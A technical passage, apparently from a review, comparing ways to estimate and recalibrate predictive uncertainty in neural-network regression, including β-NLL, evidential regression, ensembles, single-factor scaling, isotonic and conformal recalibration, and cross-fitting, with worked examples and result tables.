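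In *The segmentation ceiling*, Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) trained a network with β-NLL to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They trained it on 7,465 ultrasound videos and tested it on 1,277 others. Intervals of two stated standard deviations to either side of the estimate should have covered about 95% of the measured values, but they covered 74%. If the errors were Gaussian, the stated standard deviations were only about 56% of the right size. The abstract's description of the uncertainty as well calibrated holds only after a correction fitted on validation data, which raised the coverage to 93%.

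The correlation between stated standard deviation and absolute error was 0.29. By the formula above, perfect standard deviations would give the same correlation if they varied by about 24% around their mean, so this value alone does not show that the ranking was poor. The stated standard deviations also tended to be larger for patients with a low ejection fraction, who are rarer in the data and harder to assess. Monte Carlo dropout did worse, with uncertainties unrelated to the errors and coverage far below the stated level. But learning the variance made predictions less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a network trained on squared error.

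### Energies and forces

Chemists use networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of a group of atoms. The slope of the energy with respect to each atom's position gives the force on that atom. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) examined whether an uncertainty learned for the energy also works for the forces. In their shallow ensembles, the members share every layer except the last, and the stated variance is the spread of the members' predictions. They trained the ensembles with MVE's loss, the Gaussian NLL, using this spread as the variance.

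They scored the widths on a scale where 0% means no better than one constant width equal to the overall root-mean-square error. A score of 100% would require each width to equal the size of that prediction's actual error, which no model can know in advance. Even widths that match the true noise standard deviation usually score far below 100%. They would score 29% in the earlier example, where half of the inputs have a noise standard deviation of 1 and half have 3.

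The table shows averages over three training runs for five materials. Schäfer and colleagues had first rescaled the widths on validation data, with separate factors for energies and forces.

| Material | Energy score, NLL on energies only | Force score, NLL on energies only | Force score, NLL on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| Water | 50% | 16% | 44% |
| Barium titanate | 74% | 45% | 69% |
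| Ionic liquid | 65% | −42% | 60% |
| Amorphous carbon | 32% | −9% | 5% |

When the NLL was applied only to energies, the energy widths were informative for all five materials, but the force widths for two of them were worse than a constant width. When the forces shared the energies' correction factor, the force scores for barium titanate and the ionic liquid fell below −590%. In the ionic liquid, the force widths were much too small for boron and fluorine atoms but reasonable for the others, so a single factor could not correct both groups. Checking only the energies would not have revealed this problem.

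Adding the forces to the NLL solved most of this. The correction factors for the force widths were then between 1.0 and 1.2, so the uncorrected widths were right or slightly too narrow. The energy widths were right or slightly too broad for four materials and about 1.7 times too broad for the ionic liquid. Each pass through the ionic-liquid data took 3 to 17 times as long for a 32-member ensemble as for a single model, depending on the network. But fine-tuning an ensemble already trained on energies, using both energies and forces, gave similar widths with much less computation.

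Schäfer and colleagues also tried a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network trained on squared error. Its energy scores were below zero for three of the five materials. The network had learned nearly identical internal features for some unusual ionic-liquid structures and ordinary ones, so the last layer could not give them different widths. Fine-tuning only that layer made the score worse, but fine-tuning the whole network fixed it.

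This study did not include a plain MVE network or DER. The previous section covered two studies that compared MVE, DER and ensembles, the protein benchmark by Greenman and colleagues and the drug-response study by Iversen and colleagues. Neither gives a simple ranking of the three.

### Widths from the wrong formula

A DER network can learn a good predictive distribution and still give bad intervals if its user applies the wrong formula. As mentioned earlier, Chodavarapu (2026), in *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression*, labels the epistemic variance $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$ the total variance. The correct total, which includes the aleatoric part, is $1+\nu$ times as large, so this mistake makes every interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\nu}$. For the parcel with $\nu = 2.25$, the 95% interval based on a Gaussian would run from 46.1 to 53.9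 hours instead of 42.9 to 57.1. If the correct total matches Gaussian errors, the effect at different values of $\nu$ is:

| $\nu$ | Width compared with the correct interval | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 95% |
| 2.25 | 55% | 72% |
| 10 | 30% | 45% |
| 100 | 10% | 15% |

The mistake is almost harmless when $\nu$ is tiny, as on the cubic curve, where DER assigned nearly all the variance to epistemic uncertainty. It is worst when $\nu$ is large, which means the network's output indicates a lot of evidence, so a test on one dataset may not reveal it.

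The code may use a different formula from the one in the paper's text. The reported 90% intervals average 70.0 years wide, which matches the Gaussian formula applied to the average reported uncertainty of 21.3 years. If that uncertainty omits the aleatoric part, the correct intervals would be even wider.

Chodavarapu cut manuscript pages into small patches and estimated the date of each one. The intervals covered 92.6% of the true dates. Chodavarapu calls this the best calibration of the methods compared, although dropout's 88.2% is closer to the intended 90%. The errors in interval width were also large in both directions, with intervals too broad for most of the test images and too narrow for others. Chodavarapu reports the average error and uncertainty for the most certain 20%, 30%, 50% and 90% of patches, which is enough to calculate the averages for each group in between. If the widths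 were right and the errors Gaussian, the average error would be about 0.8 times the average stated standard deviation.

| Patches, from most to least certain | Average stated standard deviation (years) | Average error if the widths were right | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Next 10% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Next 20% | 14 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Next 40% | 30 | 24 | 2.7 |
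| Last 10% | 58 | 46 | 33 |

The widths were about half the right size for the patches a historian would rely on most, and up to nine times too large for many of the others. They seem much better for ranking predictions, since keeping only the most certain fifth of predictions reduced the average error from 5.4 years to 0.5.

The aleatoric part had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the error, while the reported total had only 0.26. Dividing the aleatoric variance by an uninformative $\nu$, as the printed formula does, would weaken the correlation. But a correct total would also correlate less well with the error if $\nu$ were small.

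A different mistake might explain DER's failure on electricity prices. Lebedev and colleagues call $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ the scale of the $t$-distribution, but it is the square of the scale. They also standardized the prices before training. If the correct scale was about 0.1 in standardized units, using its square, 0.01, would make every interval about ten times too narrow. The actual gap was similar, since intervals based on the same DER forecasts' past errors were 9.6 times as wide at the 90% level. The training loss also supports this explanation, because it would have heavily penalized a network whose distribution was this narrow. This remains a guess, because many papers describe the formula loosely but use it correctly.

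Two papers can mislead readers by using the same name for different formulas, even if both formulas are correct. DeepUQ defines aleatoric uncertainty as the scale of the $t$-distribution, while Bahl and colleagues define it as $\sqrt{\beta/(\alpha-1)}$. For the network outputs in the last row of the earlier worked example, the first definition gives 3 and the second gives 1.3.

### How far a single study can be trusted

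Test sets can contain much less independent data than their size suggests. The manuscript study's 23,514 test patches overlapped and came from only 18 pages, drawn from the same three manuscripts as the training pages. Each manuscript had a single date as its target, so a network could do well just by recognizing the manuscript. On a type of script absent from the training data, the network's error exceeded 300 years, but its epistemic uncertainty did not rise sharply. At the page level, all 18 dates fell inside their 90% intervals. That would happen about 15% of the time even if each interval had a 90% chance of containing the date, so it is weak evidence that the intervals were too broad. The electricity test has thousands of hourly prices, but they come from one market in one year, and forecast errors tend to be similar in neighbouring hours.

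Repeating the training with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the training run, but not how much it would change with another year, hospital or forest. The dependence on the run can be considerable. The coverage of the MVE network's 90% intervals for electricity prices had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points over ten runs, so a single run could easily have given 78% or 85%. The heart study's uncertainties come from a single model. Schäfer and colleagues used three seeds, and one version of the Laplace method gave usable uncertainties for barium titanate with only one of them. Their results table shows that successful run, as they state.

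The way researchers split their data also affects how well stated errors match actual ones. In the original ionic-liquid data, the validation and test structures came from different distributions, and widths corrected on the validation structures were too broad for the test structures. Schäfer and colleagues reshuffled the data to remove this difference, which makes the comparison between methods cleaner but leaves out a difficulty that users may well face.

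Outside simulations, the true noise is usually unknown, so checking coverage can test the total width of the intervals, but not how that width is split between noise and ignorance. Even with computed targets, researchers disagree about what counts as noise. Tolloso and colleagues treat molecular energies from a deterministic calculation as noise-free, whereas Dai and colleagues count the approximations in such calculations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the computed energy differs from the real one. Intervals that are calibrated against the calculation can still be too narrow for experimental results.

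## Correcting the stated width with held-out data

In the heart study, a correction fitted on validation data restored most of the missing coverage. Such corrections range from multiplying every width by a single number to training a second model on held-out residuals. They all use residuals from data that the mean was not fitted to, because fitting the mean shrinks the residuals on its own training data.

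### Why unseen targets are fairer

Suppose a network fits its mean $\hat\mu$ to a set of training targets that includes $y$. Let $y'$ be a new target at the same input. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Regier adapts a classical result about the gap between the two squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y'-\hat\mu)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat\mu)^2\big] = 2\operatorname{Cov}(y,\hat\mu).$$

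The covariance is large when the fitted mean fits the noise in its own target. In the earlier least-squares example with 50 parameters, the covariance averages 0.5, which gives the gap of 1 between the error variance on new targets and the training residual variance.

If $y$ was not used to fit the mean, its covariance with the fitted mean is zero, and the squared residual is an unbiased estimate of the squared error on new targets. Nix and Weigend relied on this when they swapped the halves of their dataset. The held-out residual still contains both the noise and the error in the fitted mean.

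### One factor for every width

The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same factor $s$. Levi and colleagues proposed it for regression and found that it did as well as much more complex methods. With the network's weights fixed, the $s$ that minimises the Gaussian NLL on $m$ held-out examples satisfies

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}.$$

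The correction multiplies every stated width by the same factor $s$, where $s^2$ is the average ratio of squared residual to stated variance on the held-out data. If the average is 4, every width doubles. The predicted means and the ranking of inputs by uncertainty stay the same. With Gaussian errors, 100 held-out examples determine $s$ to within about 7%, and 1,000 to within about 2%.

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, tested the factor on four medical tasks with three networks each. Each network output a mean and a variance and used Monte Carlo dropout. The fitted factors were all above 1, ranging from 1.46 to 6.07 for the variance output alone and from 1.26 to 3.98 when the spread from dropout was included. One network estimated age from hand scans, and its 90% intervals covered only about half of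 the true ages. If the errors were Gaussian, its widths were 2.4 times too small, which is close to the fitted factor of 2.54.

After the correction, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of targets in all cases, but some of the intervals at lower levels became too wide. Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian would explain this, because a few large residuals raise the factor applied to every prediction. Laves and colleagues also found that stopping training early could give the correct variance without any factor, but it made the mean less accurate.

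A single factor corrects the stated widths only on average. Suppose the squared residuals average 1 times the stated variance in one half of the inputs and 7 times in the other half. The overall average is 4, so the correction doubles every width. The widths in the first half were right and are now twice as wide as they should be. Those in the second half needed to grow by a factor of $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$, so they are still about a quarter too narrow, and the 95% intervals there cover only 86% of targets.

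The average is also sensitive to collapsed variances. If 999 of 1,000 held-out examples have a ratio of 1 and the last has a stated standard deviation a thousand times too small, the average ratio is about 1,001. The correction factor is then about 32, which makes the other 999 widths about 32 times too large.

A separate factor for each group can correct for differences between groups that are easy to anticipate. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) fits one factor for each forecast horizon and uses it to scale a whole covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Its proof that the estimate converges depends on the number of blocks of days sampled, because forecast errors on neighbouring days are correlated and so provide less information than independent errors.

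A correction factor fitted on familiar data cannot enable a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. When Laves and colleagues gave images of breast tissue to a network trained on hand scans, its corrected uncertainty rose only slightly.

### Isotonic recalibration

*Isotonic regression* replaces the single factor with a curve that never decreases. The curve maps the stated variance to the squared residual that typically goes with it. To fit the curve, the procedure sorts the held-out examples by stated variance and averages the squared residuals of neighbours wherever they are in the wrong order. For example, squared residuals of 1, 4, 2 and 9, listed in order of stated variance, become corrected variances of 1, 3, 3 and 9.

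This correction can fix the variances in the example of the two halves if the stated variance is also larger in the second half. If the stated variances are 1 and 2 and the true ones are 1 and 14, a rising curve can map each stated variance to the true one. If the stated variance is the same in both halves, any function of it gives both halves the same corrected variance.

This flexibility makes the curve easy to overfit, especially at its ends. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 everywhere, but the example with the smallest stated variance happens to have a residual of 0.01. The curve then starts at a variance of 0.0001 or less, and a new input assigned that variance has an expected NLL of at least about 5,000 nats.

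Jordahn and colleagues compared both corrections on networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. With a single factor, the NLL was 3.37 for a network trained on the ordinary Gaussian NLL and 3.32 for one trained on β-NLL. With isotonic regression, the values were 3.86 and 6.57 respectively. On molecular data the two corrections gave mostly similar results, although isotonic regression clearly helped Stirn and colleagues' faithful networks on several energy targets. On house prices, isotonic regression improved the ordinary network from 0.546 to 0.415.

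Laves and colleagues saw the same risk when they used a small neural network as the correction. On their smallest dataset, with 600 calibration images, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36, while a single factor raised it to 0.15. On the larger datasets the two corrections did about equally well.

### Conformal intervals

*Conformal prediction* gives up on correcting the whole distribution and corrects one interval at a time. In exchange, it guarantees coverage without assuming Gaussian errors or a good model. For a network that states a mean and a standard deviation, the steps for a coverage level of $1-\delta$ are:

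1. Train the network, then set aside $n$ labelled examples that it has not seen.
2. For each of them, compute the score $|y_i-\mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new input, report the interval $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 held-out examples and a level of 95%, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If $q$ is 3.2, the intervals extend 3.2 stated standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96.

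If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This reasoning requires only that the examples be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. A new hospital or a changing market breaks this condition, as in the shifts that Gustafsson and colleagues tested.

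The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out examples, the true coverage varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

More importantly, the coverage is guaranteed only on average over inputs, which is the weakest of the three standards described at the start. In the example of the two halves, with Gaussian errors, $q$ is about 4.35. The intervals then cover nearly every target in the first half and 90% in the second, which averages to 95%. They are more than twice as wide as they should be in the first half and 16% too narrow in the second. The conformal step therefore corrects the overall coverage exactly but doesn't change the relative widths of the network's intervals.

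If the score leaves out $\sigma(x)$, every interval has the same width, a limitation that *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) points out. To make the widths adjust to local noise, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) starts from networks trained on the Gaussian NLL, among others.

### Conformal correction of evidential outputs

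*ConfEviSurrogate* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a conformal step to DER. Its network approximates computationally demanding physical simulations. It takes a few simulation settings and outputs the four NIG parameters for every voxel, or grid point, of a three-dimensional volume. The loss is the original DER loss plus the term that Wu and colleagues proposed to counter vanishing gradients.

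The starting interval comes from the Student's $t$-distribution, so it uses DER's total width and does not depend on the split between noise and ignorance. For each voxel, Duan and colleagues measure how far the true value lies below the lower end or above the upper end in each calibration run, counting the distance as negative when the value lies inside. They use a high quantile of these distances to set how far each end moves outwards or inwards.

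They used 128 simulations for training and 200 for calibration on a cosmology problem, and 2,000 for each on a fluid problem. Before calibration, coverage matched the stated levels only loosely and clearly deviated at the lower levels. Afterwards, coverage was close to the stated levels and the intervals were noticeably narrower, so DER's intervals had mostly been too broad. On the cosmology problem, 50 calibration runs worked nearly as well as 200. For an ocean model with only 90 simulations, they could not set any aside for calibration and left the intervals uncorrected.

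For 90% intervals, the printed algorithm takes the 90% quantile separately at each end, so about 10% of values can fall below the interval and another 10% above it, leaving coverage of about 80%. The guarantee requires the 95% quantile at each end. The code probably uses the 95% quantile, since the measured coverage matched the stated levels. With 50 calibration runs, however, a finite interval of this kind can guarantee at most 96% coverage.

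The coverage guarantee also applies to each voxel separately. Each cosmology volume has 16.8 million voxels, so even intervals with exactly 95% coverage miss the true value at an average of about 840,000 voxels per volume.

*CalPro* (2026), a method for protein structures, also uses NIG outputs but brings the conformal step into training. It adds a smooth approximation of the conformal quantile to the loss, which pushes the network towards calibrated intervals. This enforces calibration only approximately, so it does not replace computing the exact quantile on held-out data.

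### A variance output fitted afterwards

If the relative widths are wrong, held-out data can train the variance output itself. Jordahn and colleagues first train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. They then fit the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase, but they leave out the joint training that followed and read the variance from several layers of the network:

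$$\sigma_l^2(x) = \ln\big(1+e^{\,w_l^\top z_l(x)}\big),$$

where $z_l(x)$ are the activations of layer $l$ and $w_l$ are the only new weights. Each layer gets its own variance output, or head. The final prediction is an equal mixture of the resulting Gaussians, which all share the frozen network's mean.

Several layers are used because the last one may lack information needed to predict the variance, as in the earlier example with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Jordahn and colleagues call this loss of information *representation collapse*. They argue that Gaussian regression is more exposed to it than classification. A smooth classifier has to pass through probabilities near one half between classes, so it expresses some uncertainty there, but in Gaussian regression a smooth mean does not constrain the variance in this way.

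The last layer can also fail even when the features have lost no information. A linear head can only make the variance rise in one direction of the feature space, so it cannot represent noise that grows in every direction away from some central region.

To find out which problem was more common, Jordahn and colleagues replaced the linear head on the last layer with a small neural network. With a well-chosen weight penalty, this closed the gap to the best intermediate layer fully on 10 of 13 targets and partly on another. So the last layer usually still contained the information, but in a form that a linear head could not use. Only two targets, one molecular property and age predicted from photographs, looked like genuine collapse. But the small network failed badly with the wrong penalty and needed about a hundred times as many parameters as the mixture of linear heads.

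The 13 targets were ten properties from QM9, a collection of small molecules, plus the ages, California house prices and the release years of songs. The competing networks all learned the variance jointly with the mean and then received a single correction factor from the same held-out data. The table shows the NLL (lower is better) for six of the targets.

| Target | Ordinary NLL, uncorrected | Ordinary NLL, one factor | β-NLL, one factor | Faithful, one factor | Heads fitted afterwards |
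|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy (HOMO) | 281 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Polarizability | 127 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from photographs | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| House prices | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Song release year | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The largest differences are between the first two columns. For the internal energy, the drop from 28.5 to −2.93 implies that the uncorrected widths were roughly eight times too small. Joint training had mostly ranked the variances correctly but got their scale wrong, so a single scaling factor corrected most of the error. The factor made little difference on the house prices and songs, probably because training stopped before the variance could collapse.

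After this correction, the older methods did well and had similar mean errors. So a method could have looked bad in earlier comparisons because it lacked a correction factor that takes seconds to fit.

The new heads had the best NLL on 10 of the 13 targets, and β-NLL was best on the other three. On four molecular energies, the new heads were the only method whose widths varied usefully between inputs. On polarizability, their mean was poor because it came from the squared-error networks, which had nearly twice the error of the ordinary NLL networks and varied a lot between runs. On one of the energies, the new heads needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat the corrected networks.

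Part of the advantage comes from the mixture, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. When Jordahn and colleagues fitted one head with a single Gaussian output to all layers together, it had a worse NLL than the corrected ordinary network on 5 of the 13 targets. Every method also used the held-out data to decide when to stop training the mean, so these data were not fully independent of the fitted mean.

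They also compared coverage with conformal intervals, averaged over the 13 targets. Widths are relative to conformal intervals of constant width.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Coverage of 99% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL, one factor | 93.7% | 1.58 | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| β-NLL, one factor | 93.3% | 1.29 | 98.0% | 0.78 |
| Mixture of heads | 94.3% | 1.40 | 98.8% | 1.03 |
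| One head on all layers | 89.4% | 1.00 | 96.9% | 0.62 |
| Conformal, constant width | 89.9% | 1.00 | 99.0% | 1.00 |
| Conformal, scaled by the ordinary NLL network | 89.7% | 1.11 | 98.9% | 1.09 |

The networks with one factor gave intervals that were too wide at 90% and too narrow at 99%, which again points to heavy-tailed errors. Only the conformal intervals had the right coverage at both levels. When Jordahn and colleagues adjusted their intervals to cover exactly 90% of the test targets, the average width was almost the same as for constant-width intervals (0.99 for the mixture and 1.02 for the single head), but the median width was 11% and 15% smaller, respectively. So the learned variances made most intervals narrower and a minority much wider.

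The method is most attractive for models that take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues added heads to two networks trained on 100 million molecular structures, and fitted the heads on 10,000 held-out structures. Replacing a constant width with the heads' predictions lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for one network and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other. Once the activations are stored, fitting the heads takes about an hour on an ordinary processor.

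### Cross-fitting

Holding data out has a cost when labels are scarce. With 1,000 examples, reserving 200 leaves 800 for the mean and only 200 for the variance. *Cross-fitting* avoids most of this loss:

1. Split the data into, say, ten equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a mean network on the other nine and compute its residuals on the fold it has not seen.
3. Pool the residuals from all ten folds and train one variance network on them.
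4. For a new input, combine the mean from one of the ten networks with the variance.

Each mean network now trains on 900 examples, and the variance network trains on all 1,000. Each residual still comes from a mean network that did not train on that example.

Regier tested this on *neural posterior estimation*, where a network learns to infer a simulator's hidden settings from the simulator's output. When the network predicts a Gaussian, this is mean variance estimation with many targets. The main test had 10,000 training examples, a known exact answer, and 200 unknowns, each observed once with noise. The ratio in the table is the average squared residual over the stated variance, so 1 is ideal and higher values mean overconfidence.

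| Method | Ratio | Log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.095 | −141.3 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL with β = 1 | 1.082 | −140.4 | 0.233 |
| Stop-gradient loss | 1.090 | −141.1 | 0.235 |
| Standard training, one factor | 1.002 | −140.9 | 0.234 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | −128.4 | 0.212 |
| Cross-fitting, but with residuals on seen data | 1.150 | −129.5 | 0.212 |
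| Exact answer | 1 | −122.8 | 0.200 |

The stop-gradient loss, adapted from faithful regression, stayed overconfident for the same reason as β-NLL, which is that it still fits the variance to training residuals. The second-to-last row isolates this effect because it has the same means as cross-fitting and differs only in the residuals used to train the variance network. Its ratio is the worst in the table.

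Even so, most of the 13 nats that cross-fitting gained came from better means, and only about 1 came from the held-out residuals. Standard training has to stop before the variance becomes too small, often before the mean is at its best, but separate mean networks can train until they stop improving. Regier also averaged three mean networks per fold in this test. With one per fold, the log-likelihood was −133.9. A single factor corrected the ratio but gained only 0.4 nats because it cannot improve the mean.

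Averaging the predictions of all ten folds' networks would improve the mean further, but the variance network was not trained on that average's residuals, so the stated widths would be too broad.

Cross-fitting with K folds takes roughly K times as much computation as standard training, unless the networks are small enough to train in parallel. On a larger problem, reconstructing images of distant galaxies, training took about an hour instead of under ten minutes. The benefit depends on the number of targets. In the Gaussian test, cross-fitting and standard training performed about equally well with 2 or 10 unknowns, and cross-fitting was slightly worse with 50. For a regression with one target and plenty of data, a held-out set and a single factor may therefore do nearly as well.
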